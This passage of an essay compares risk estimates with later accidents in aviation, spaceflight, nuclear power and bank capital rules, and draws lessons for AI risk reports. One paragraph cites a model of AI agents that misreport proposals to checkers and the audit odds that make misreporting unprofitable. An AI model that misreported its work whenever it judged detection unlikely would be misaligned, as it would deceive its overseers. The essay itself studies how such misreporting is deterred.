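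The stated likelihood was a word, "improbable", and it rested on the assumption that a long record of safe flights made a fire unlikely. Most of those involved seem to have sincerely believed this. Haddon-Cave rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety" and instead blamed structure, culture and procedure.

There was also pressure to leave the rating alone. The ministry's logistics organization had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years, and a former senior officer told the review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Grading H73 higher would have meant more work on an aircraft due for replacement. But this pressure affected the whole organization, and nothing in the review's summary suggests that anyone ordered the team to choose "improbable". The evidence against BAE is stronger, because it hid the number of open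 hazards, which was not an error of judgment about fire. In October 2009, BAE apologized and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

### Risk cases instead of safety cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the ministry to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the dangers instead of from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. The regulator and the armed services would write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each aircraft type would have one short document, backed by a single register of risks and kept up to date throughout its life.

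He also wanted the document to claim less. The military standard defined a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case" that a system is safe. He proposed "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", where ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable". A team can admit to an open hazard more easily if it has to show that it is managing the risks than if it has to prove that the aircraft is safe.

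The ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations by December 2009, as he noted that month, and it set up an independent Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The name "risk case" did not last, and a later official manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "safety cases". Whitehead, Jun and Waterson studied RAF staff in 2010–2011 and again in 2016. They found that in the early period, fear of litigation, habitual rule-breaking and a shortage of safety expertise had held back change, while leadership, training and publicity had helped it. Moving the work in-house is not enough by itself, since the ministry's own team gave H73 its final rating. AI developers also write the risk reports on their own models.

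### How a severity class sets a limit

The people who approved the Nimrod's safety case broke several of their own rules. The 737 MAX crashes are harder to blame on broken rules, because Boeing and the US regulator, the FAA, both maintained that the airplane's certification had complied with the regulations. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that if a compliant airplane model could have two crashes in less than five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

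In airliner certification, engineers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic according to how bad its consequences would be, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be. By the usual convention, a major failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one no more than once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, these limits allow up to ten major failures of a given kind every year, but only one catastrophic failure in a thousand years. Reclassifying a failure from catastrophic to major therefore loosens the requirement by a factor of 10,000 without any change to the aircraft.

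The key failure on the 737 MAX involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The new model's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added this software to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. A false reading from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

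Boeing classified unintended activation in normal flight as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the stabilizer moving, correct it without exceptional skill or strength, and, if the movement continued, follow a memorized procedure to switch off the stabilizer's electric motor. If the crew did all this, the failure would give them some extra work but not cause a crash.

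The classification therefore depended on a demanding assumption about how crews would respond. Suppose unintended activation happens once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that the major class allows. The resulting crashes stay within one per billion hours only if at most one crew in 10,000 fails to cope, since 1/100,000 × 1/10,000 is one in a billion. Boeing could classify the failure as major without defending any such figure, because the class assumed a competent response.

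Boeing tested the assumption under easier conditions than a real failure would create. In a simulator, its engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would and watched how pilots reacted. They did not simulate the faulty sensor. On a real flight, a false reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling at low speed. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and the classification stayed the same.

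### Three crews with the same fault

The NTSB compared the assumptions with what happened on three flights, using data from the preliminary accident reports.

On the flight before the first crash, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia countered several MCAS movements before the captain switched off the motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and flew the rest of the way with manual trim. On 29 October 2018, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully correct, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

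On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew had a similar fault just after takeoff. They discussed the switches that cut off the motor and apparently used them, as the procedure required. But the nose was already well down, and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls to fly level. About half a minute before impact the motor seems to have been back on, and MCAS made one more movement. All 157 people on board died.

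None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and two of them lost their aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, and other crews may have handled the same fault without anyone recording it. Even so, two losses in three flights would be almost impossible if only one crew in 10,000 failed to cope.

Much of this looks like honest error. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were the same for all its models and consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. The NTSB found that the guidance allowed such assumptions but did not clearly explain how to account for several alerts at once. The House committee found that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. An engineer with no commercial motive could have followed the guidance and assigned the same class.

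The committee's evidence of pressure is also substantial. Democratic staff wrote its report, but they had some 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The report describes production pressure, a plan to downplay MCAS, a design goal of limiting additional pilot training, and a 10-second test scenario that a Boeing test pilot had called "catastrophic". A more severe class would have invited more scrutiny of MCAS and perhaps more training, which gave Boeing a motive to keep the milder one. The test result is evidence that someone at Boeing had grounds for doubt. Neither proves that the motive determined the class, since Boeing made the same assumptions about aircraft developed without the same pressure.

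The assessment was wrong about what pilots would do after the sensor failed. This was a more serious weakness than the stated limit of about one failure in 100,000 flight hours, because even an accurate estimate of how often the sensor failed would not have corrected it. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA for better ways to check assumptions about pilots, including how they respond to several warnings together.

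### The forecast after the first crash

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA made a much more accurate risk calculation using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, a standard way to estimate how many accidents a known fault will cause across a fleet. The FAA estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people.

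The FAA had already issued an emergency directive that told crews how to respond to the fault, and it let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing rewrote the software. The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed before the new software was ready. In preliminary findings quoted by Good Morning America, the House committee wrote that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash.

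Defenders of risk estimates can fairly cite this episode. The original classification had made the fault look manageable, but a later calculation showed that it was likely to kill thousands of people. The FAA had reason to hope for a low figure because it had certified the aircraft, yet it produced a high one. The number was neither false nor rigged, but people did not act strongly enough on it.

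Stating the forecast as a total over several decades may have made delay easier to accept. Fifteen crashes over that time is roughly one every two or three years, and fewer at first, while the fleet is small, so a few months of flying with a directive in place could seem a modest risk. But the directive depended on crews recognizing the fault and carrying out the procedure in time, and a similar assumption had just failed. A limit fixed in advance, like those Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI, would have left officials less room to reason this way.

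### Assessments that never reach an inquiry

Both inquiries began because aircraft had crashed. Such inquiries can show how an assessment failed but not how often assessments fail, because nobody holds them for flights that land safely. Suppose that 60% of all safety cases are box-ticking exercises, and that box-ticking has no effect on accidents. Investigators of ten crashes would still find about six box-ticking safety cases, and each one would look like a cause. To find out whether box-ticking contributed to the crashes, they would also need to know how common it is in the safety cases of aircraft that have not crashed.

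Successful assessments are also hard to see, because no accident draws attention to them. If the Nimrod team had looked into H73 and moved the duct or fitted fire suppression, XV230 might have flown until it retired, and few people outside the RAF would have heard of its safety case. Investigators now know which hazard proved fatal, but in 2004 H73 was one entry in a long list, and a fair judgment of the team would have to consider how the other entries looked at the time.

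Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases, but he did not compare the accident records of aircraft with good and bad safety cases. The House committee called two such crashes of a new airliner model extraordinary, given how much safer aviation had become over the previous two decades. Manufacturers had been sorting failures into severity classes throughout that time. The improvement in safety doesn't prove that the classes made flying safer, since training, maintenance and engines also improved, but it counts against treating the 737 MAX as a typical result of the method.

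## Calculated risks compared with later accidents

A back-test compares past risk estimates with the whole operating record, including the flights and years without accidents, which an accident inquiry doesn't count. The space shuttle and commercial nuclear reactors have records long enough for a rough test. Both also have careful estimates that nobody has shown to be rigged, so the test can show how wrong a careful estimate may be even when nobody is trying to mislead.

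### The shuttle's risk in hindsight

As the shuttle program was ending, NASA calculated how dangerous its earlier flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) started from the latest probabilistic risk assessment, which drew on 30 years of flights and two accidents. Hamlin's team changed the model to match the shuttle's design at selected earlier flights and reran it. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) gives the resulting risk of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, as about one in 12. A Florida Today article quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives slightly higher figures, one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in 10 for each of the next 16.

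The risk hardly improved over those 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of risk. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a federal rule. More debris then hit the shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80%. Changes after the Columbia accident cut it by about 35%, and by the last flights it was about one in 90.

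The shuttle was lost twice in 135 flights, or once in 68. If the newspaper's figures are right, NASA should have expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and it had one. The chance of one or none was about one in four, so either NASA was a little lucky or the model slightly overstates the risk. Two losses are too few to show which, since they are compatible with an average risk from about one in 560 to one in 19. They rule out management's figure of one in 100,000, because at that risk the chance of two losses would be about one in a million.

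Benjamin and colleagues then asked what a detailed assessment would have found before Challenger. They assigned the two kinds of accident that destroyed the shuttles, booster failure and debris strikes during ascent, the low probabilities they had at the end of the program, as if neither accident had happened. Just before Challenger's last flight, the recalculated risk was about five times the estimate this produced. If the real risk was one in 10, a careful assessment would have put it at about one in 50. By the 87th flight, the ratio had fallen to about three.

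The factor of five is a reconstruction, because nobody carried out that assessment in 1986. An analyst who took the eroded O-rings seriously might have got closer. In 1983 R. K. Weatherwax relied more on data than an earlier study had and put the risk at about one in 35. NASA's own, more detailed studies put it at one in 131 in 1995 and one in 234 in 1998. The shuttle had become safer by then, but Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, still find such assessments many times more favorable than the recalculated risk.

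NASA knew about the O-ring and foam problems before the accidents, so Benjamin and colleagues call these risks "underappreciated" rather than unknown. They add that NASA had not properly checked its model of foam hitting the front edge of the wing. The shuttle program manager, John Shannon, was too generous when he told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was.

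Williams and colleagues blame the low estimates largely on a method that concentrates on hardware. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a wrong exponent in the flight software. The people checking the software missed the error, and launch staff who noticed something odd did not follow it up. Analysts can't estimate the chance of such mistakes from the failure rates of valves and engines. Williams and colleagues instead ask experts to score a program on human causes of failure. For one version of the Titan, their method gave a 4.5% chance of failure, compared with a recorded failure rate of 6.7%. The scores for individual causes matched the record much less well, so the near agreement on the total may be partly luck.

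Some of the gap comes from applying an estimate to the wrong stage of a rocket's life. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) explain that these assessments usually describe a mature rocket, after engineers have found and fixed its early defects. They counted the first two flights of new or heavily modified US rockets since 1980, leaving out inexperienced developers, and found that 15 of 151 launches failed, or about one in 10. They estimate that a rocket's risk of failure on its first flight can be ten times its eventual risk, so an estimate that is about right for the fiftieth launch could be far too low for the first.

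### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The reactor estimate is a cleaner test because analysts published it before the accidents. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led a three-year project that applied fault trees and event trees to nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

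By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate.

Suppose that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate. If the true rate were one in 24,000, we would expect about 0.6 accidents in that time, and the chance of three or more would be only about 2.5%. If it were one in 1,700, we would expect almost nine, and the chance of three or fewer would be about 2.5%. Any rate between those two is reasonably compatible with the three accidents that occurred. The study's estimate of one in 20,000 is just inside that range and implies about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. The record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low but doesn't prove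 it.

The result also depends on what counts as one accident. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because it had a single cause, but Rasmussen's estimate was for each reactor, and three reactors melted. Counting them separately gives five melts in total, or one in about 3,000 reactor-years. The same tsunami disabled all three reactors, so this is weaker evidence against the estimate than five independent melts would be. There is also a case for leaving out Chernobyl, which would lower the count, because Rasmussen's team analyzed American light-water reactors and never meant their estimate to cover Chernobyl's Soviet design.

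The observed accident rate also depends on which years are counted. Benjamin and colleagues note that the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one in 2,000, which is ten times the prediction. A count that stops soon after an accident will tend to make the rate look high. Including 2013 to 2024 lowers the rate, because there were no further core melts and roughly 400 operating reactors added about 5,000 reactor-years. That makes three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 6,700. If the study's estimate is right, the chance of at least three accidents in that time rises to about 8%.

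Benjamin and colleagues think the study was roughly right about the dangers it covered, but its overall risk estimate was too low because it missed others. The study had not allowed for the poor control-room instruments that left operators at Three Mile Island without information they needed. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time included. Fukushima is then the only accident from a known type of risk, and a rate of one in 15,000 is close to the study's figure. The explanation is plausible, but a single accident can't confirm a rate, and people can easily argue after an accident about whether the analysis "covered" it.

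### Error bands and the executive summary

The study drew criticism long before there were accidents to compare it with. Congressman Morris Udall complained about it, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study "a conscientious and honest effort". They could not tell whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain the error bands around it were too narrow.

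The reviewers found mistakes in both directions. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident and had often used regulators' cautious assumptions, which made the estimate too high. It had also handled failures with a common cause poorly, like the shared fuel tank in the hospital example, which made the estimate too low. The reviewers doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk. They pointed out that no set of fault trees can be complete.

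Defenders of the study agreed that its error bands were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier work for the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study's estimate was probably 12 times too high and at most too low by a factor of less than four, but it also finds the error bands too small by a factor of 13. The accidents since then have made it hard to believe that the estimate was 12 times too high. If the true rate were one core melt in 240,000 reactor-years, the chance of even two in 15,080 reactor-years would have been only about one in 500.

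This is the best evidence in either record for false precision without bad faith. The reviewers accepted that the analysts were honest, and critics and defenders agreed that the analysts had overstated how precisely they knew the risk. The presentation to the public is harder to excuse. According to an NRC history, some officials at its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. The executive summary, the part most politicians and members of the public read, put too little emphasis on the uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident. The NRC announced in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Lewis told the commission that the summary was really a public statement about reactor safety and did not belong in the report.

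In January 1979 the NRC told Congress in a policy statement that it was withdrawing its endorsement of the summary and no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). But it wanted its staff to use risk assessment more. They could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or rules, as long as they took the criticisms into account and did not base decisions mainly on those probabilities.

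### A margin for what the analysis misses

Engineers routinely reserve part of a spacecraft's budget and weight allowance for surprises. Benjamin and colleagues propose doing the same with risk. A regulator or agency sets the highest total risk it will accept. Analysts can calculate only the known part of the total risk, so the limit on the calculated risk must be lower. If the unknown and underappreciated risks are r times as large as the known ones, the calculated risk must be no more than the total limit divided by 1 + r.

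Suppose an agency will accept a one-in-100 chance of losing a crew, and analysts calculate a risk of one in 200 for a new capsule. Without a margin, the capsule passes. If r is 4, as it was for the early shuttle, the likely total risk is five times the calculated risk, or one in 40, and the capsule fails. It would need a calculated risk of one in 500 or lower to pass.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest values of r from the histories of several rockets. The last column applies them to the limit in this example.

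| Type of system | Suggested r | Highest calculated risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, with risk no longer falling | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety first | about 1 | 1 in 200 |
| New, with moderate time pressure, and cost and schedule at least as important as safety | about 2 | 1 in 300 |
| New technology or scale, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 4 | 1 in 500 |
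| Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, and safety a low priority | up to 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

An organization that chose the row with the strictest limit would be admitting that it was rushing and cared more about its schedule than about safety, so the managers who most need a large margin are probably the least likely to ask for one. NASA's safety handbook tells each program to keep a margin below the limit that a higher authority sets, but managers who want to fly have a reason to keep that margin small. It would be safer for someone outside the program to choose r before seeing the calculated risk.

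Multiplying the known risk to allow for unknown risks also means that if engineers make the known risk ten times smaller, the allowance becomes ten times smaller too. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by arguing that many safety measures protect against more than one danger. After Columbia, for example, astronauts began inspecting the shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the same inspections could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. They concede that the argument fails when engineers fix one narrow problem. It fails completely when analysts have lowered the known risk only by changing an assumption.

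In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) add "unknown causes" to the fault tree as another way for the system to fail, instead of using the fixed multiplier. They calculate the probability of unknown causes from what experts believe about the total probability of failure. If the experts expect a 30% chance of failure and the known causes account for 10%, unknown causes must have a probability of (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or about 22%. The full method also revises the experts' belief in light of the analysis, but somebody still has to supply that belief at the start. For rockets, history limits how optimistic it can be. The best rockets have failed about once in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli would doubt any claim that a new design will fail less than once in 500. For a technology without such a history, the starting belief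 depends much more on the experts' judgment.

Even with a good historical record, judgment can change a risk estimate a great deal. Cross and Vesely start with a first-flight risk of about one in 7 for an imaginary rocket, then lower it to about one in 11 by giving its developer credit for testing and for parts that have flown before. Full credit, equal to ten successful flights, would lower it to one in 75. A reviewer who accepts a company's own account of its testing could therefore reduce the estimate tenfold without any change to the rocket.

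A stricter limit still gives analysts a number to reach. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) observe in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* that analysts do less modeling once the answer looks good enough. When the NRC required operators of American nuclear plants to examine their plants' weaknesses, it set no official target for core damage, but most operators reported figures comfortably below the target they thought it had in mind. The plants may have been that safe, but if analysts check bad results more thoroughly than good ones, their risk estimates will tend to be too low even if every calculation is honest.

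### Finding the largest risks

A risk assessment can get the total wrong and still show engineers which parts need the most attention. The shuttle tile study, as Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe it, traced 85% of the tile risk to 15% of the tiles, so an average tile in that group carried about 32 times as much risk as an average tile outside it. NASA could use that result to decide which tiles to inspect most carefully. Even if every probability in the study had been five times too low, the same tiles would still have ranked highest.

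Rasmussen's team also found that a fault involving one-way valves was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in pressurized-water reactors, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it. The study had also identified small leaks of cooling water and human error as important dangers, but Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. Six months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had missed the problem with the instruments, but it had identified this kind of accident as an important danger.

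Rankings are less reliable when the errors are concentrated in a few places. Most of the risk that an assessment would have missed before Challenger came from the boosters and debris, so the assessment would probably have ranked both too low. More detailed fault trees might not have corrected this, but engineers had already seen signs of both problems on earlier flights. Youngblood and Dezfuli recommend that engineers define in advance how a system should behave in normal use. Whenever the system behaves differently, even on a flight that ends safely, they would have to reopen the safety case and either prevent a repeat or limit the harm it could do.

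## Why a limit on estimated risk can draw low estimates

Careful analysts can underestimate a risk even without pressure to do so. A limit adds pressure, because an estimate above it brings delay and expense instead of a license or a launch. That pressure can lower estimates even if nobody lies, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

### Choosing among defensible analyses

Suppose a chemical plant's true risk of a fatal explosion is 3 in 10,000 a year, and the regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows the true figure, and any estimate depends on choices about which competent people disagree, such as which failure records to use and how far to trust the operators to react in time. Assume these choices make an estimate too high as often as too low, typically by a factor of about three. More exactly, the base-10 logarithm of the estimate is normally distributed around the logarithm of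 the true risk, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The plant passes only if its estimate is at least three times too low. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477, or 0.95 standard deviations, and a normal variable falls at least that far below its average about 17% of the time. So if the company commissions one analysis and submits the result, whatever it is, this unsafe plant has about a one-in-six chance of passing.

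If the company commissions five independent analyses and submits the lowest, the plant fails only when all five are above the limit. The chance of that is 0.83⁵, or 39%, so the plant passes 61% of the time. The lowest of the five estimates is typically a little over a quarter of the true risk. All five analysts did honest work, and the managers may sincerely think they chose the best analysis, since a favorable result looks more plausible to people who already believe their plant is safe.

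This calculation assumes that the five errors are independent. Analysts who rely on the same data will share some mistakes, and if half of the variance in their errors is common to all five, the plant's chance of passing drops to about 44%. The calculation also assumes that the regulator never learns of the other four analyses. A regulator who saw all five and used the middle estimate would pass the plant only about 4% of the time. Five analyses can therefore lead to a much better or much worse decision than one, depending on who picks the figure.

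Asking for a second analysis is reasonable in itself. A plant whose true risk was a third of the limit would fail its first analysis about 17% of the time, and its owners would be right to want another. The bias arises when companies re-examine only the results that fail.

The economist Jean-Edouard Colliard calls a similar difficulty in banking a "hidden model" problem. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public. The international Basel rules let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need, so a bank that reports less risk can lend more. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, assumes that a bank knows which of several plausible models is right but can, with some effort, report a more favorable one. It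 may have to spend time persuading its supervisor, for example. The bank reports the more favorable model when the extra lending is worth more to it than the effort.

The theory also suggests how to tell strategy from honest error. Honest errors should not depend on what the bank stands to gain. If banks choose models strategically, their estimates should become more optimistic when demand for loans rises or when they are short of capital. Several studies have found that banks' estimates are more optimistic when their capital is low.

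### A gain today against a penalty later

A company tempted to understate a risk may also worry about being caught. Let G be what it gains now from a low figure, p the chance that somebody later shows the figure to be too low, and L what it then pays. Let δ be the value today of a dollar paid at that later date. Understating the risk is profitable if G is greater than δ × p × L.

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by understating its risk, the chance of discovery is 10% and the penalty is $150 million. An immediate penalty would have an expected cost of $15 million, enough to deter the company. If the penalty comes five years later and the company discounts the future at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $9.3 million, and understating the risk is profitable. For a manager who expects to have left by then, the cost may be close to zero.

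If only an accident can expose the low figure, the penalty has to be very large. The chemical plant has about a 0.3% chance of exploding in ten years, so offsetting a $10 million gain would take a penalty of more than $3.3 billion, even without discounting. An explosion also wouldn't prove dishonesty, since it is only three times as likely at the plant's true risk as at the limit.

Audits help because they can find a bad estimate before an accident. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI agents that submit proposals for checking, works out when misreporting stops being worthwhile. If a misleading report takes as much effort to prepare as an honest one, and detection cancels the gain, the condition is p × (G + L) ≥ G, where p is the chance of detection, G is the gain and L is the penalty. Catching one misleading report in five is therefore enough if the penalty is at least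 four times the gain. For a very small risk, however, it is hard to know that a report is misleading.

Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, asks how a regulator should set penalties and capital requirements together. In the simplest version of her model, a bank makes an investment of size 1 that fails with probability ω, which only the bank knows. It reports a probability ω′, must hold capital K(ω′), and pays a penalty T(ω′) if the investment fails. Its expected payoff is

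1 − K(ω′) − ω × T(ω′).

The capital requirement K rises with the reported risk ω, so without penalties every bank would report the lowest risk it could. The regulator therefore sets higher penalties T for banks that reported low risks. Telling the truth is best for the bank when K′(ω) = −ω × T′(ω), where the primes mean rates of change. A slight understatement then adds as much in expected penalties as it saves in capital, so the bank gains nothing from it.

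These invented figures satisfy that condition. A bank that reports a 25% risk must hold capital of 0.6 and pays a penalty of 0.8 if it fails. A bank that reports 50% must hold 0.8 and pays 0.2. If the true risk is 50%, a bank that reports it honestly expects 1 − 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it reports 25% instead, it expects 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0, so it does better by being honest. Without the penalties, it would get 0.2 by being honest and 0.4 by understating the risk.

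The scheme depends on collecting the penalty. Sizova requires only that a bank's payoff not be negative on average, but a failed bank may be unable to pay. If the dishonest bank in this example can lose no more than the 0.4 it gained, its expected payoff rises to 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and lying is again better than honesty.

Colliard finds that this problem is worst when the competing models agree about ordinary losses and differ only about extreme ones. A bank that reports the most optimistic model may borrow heavily, and by the time losses are large enough to discredit the model, the bank is bankrupt. To discourage this, the regulator could rescue only those failing banks that had reported high risks, require enough capital that even the most optimistic banks would survive long enough to be punished, or pay banks to report high risks. All of these are expensive or politically awkward.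 A company that had caused a catastrophe with AI might be no easier to punish than a bankrupt bank.

Colliard concludes that when penalties are impossible, capital requirements should respond less to reported risk, so that banks gain less by understating it. The later *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2019) adds supervisors who audit the models. Making requirements less responsive to reported risk then also reduces the supervisors' auditing costs.

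Trying to do this with a minimum capital requirement for every bank, whatever risk its model estimates, can backfire. The minimum makes the safest banks lend less, which raises interest rates and makes lending more profitable. Riskier banks that are still above the minimum then have more reason to understate their risk.

### What a clean record can show

These schemes need outcomes that show whether an estimate was too low, and for very rare events there may be none for a long time. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight independently had a chance q of losing the crew, the chance of 24 safe flights was (1 − q)^24, which is 5% when q is about 12%. The record therefore showed, with 95% confidence, only that the risk was below about 12%.

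When the number of trials, n, is large, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3/n. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to show that the risk was below one in 100,000, as managers said. At the sixty flights a year that NASA first promised, that would have taken 5,000 years.

The 24 flights also did almost nothing to settle the disagreement between managers and engineers. If the engineers' figure of one in 100 was right, the chance of a clean record was 79%, and if the managers' figure of one in 100,000 was right, it was nearly 100%. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the first flight should afterward have given the managers' figure only a 56% chance of being right. Years without an accident can't confirm a very low estimate, but an accident can quickly discredit one, as the loss of Challenger then did.

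*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that, if the true rate were above the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures in the test. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, but that probability also depends on what someone believed before the test. A complete set of prior beliefs is hard to justify, so the paper uses a method that needs only part of one, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then assumes the least favorable full set of beliefs consistent with that part.

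Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show how much these beliefs matter. If we start with no opinion about a program's reliability and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. An even chance of lasting another billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure. If engineers can test for only 1,000 hours and need to show an even chance of surviving a million, they essentially have to believe the program is that reliable before they start testing.

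Fixing faults during testing helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini examined a military-style command and control program that, by its 40th failure, had been tested for 22 times as long as it could then run on average without failing. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

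A developer's good reputation doesn't close the gap. If ten of its comparable products all met a very strict standard, and we knew nothing else about its methods, we should put the chance that the next one will meet it at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 11 in 12. Combining this with a clean test record justifies more confidence than either alone, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

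Littlewood and Strigini still think very low limits are meaningful. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of a single such failure in 30 years, which the public can reasonably want. But nobody can demonstrate in advance that a complex software design meets that limit. A back-test can't enforce such a limit on one operator either. The chemical plant has a 99.7% chance of a clean decade at its true risk, and would have a 99.9% chance if it met the limit.

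### The chance that the argument is wrong

When the record is too short to check an estimate, people have to rely on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if that argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

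A safety report supplies only the first probability on the right, P(X given A). Suppose this probability is one in a million, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk would be one in 100 if it were. The first product is almost exactly one in a million, and the second is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

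A limit on the reported figure can then direct effort to the wrong place. If the company improves the plant so that the reported figure falls tenfold, to one in ten million, the total risk falls only from 11 to about 10.1 in a million. If it instead spends the money on checking the analysis, and halves the chance of an undetected flaw, the total risk falls to about six in a million, but the reported figure, which the regulator compares with the limit, does not improve.

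Assuming a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where staff know that a mistake could kill someone, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. These are rough comparisons, since a reactor study gets far more checking than a drug chart, but the study would have to be extraordinarily good for the chance of a flaw to be as low as one in a million.

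In an extreme example from finance, Colliard recounts that Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row in August 2007 that, according to its internal models, should each have happened only once in 10^135 years. It is much easier to believe that the models were wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10^−40, and objects that the chance of an error in the estimate must be far larger.

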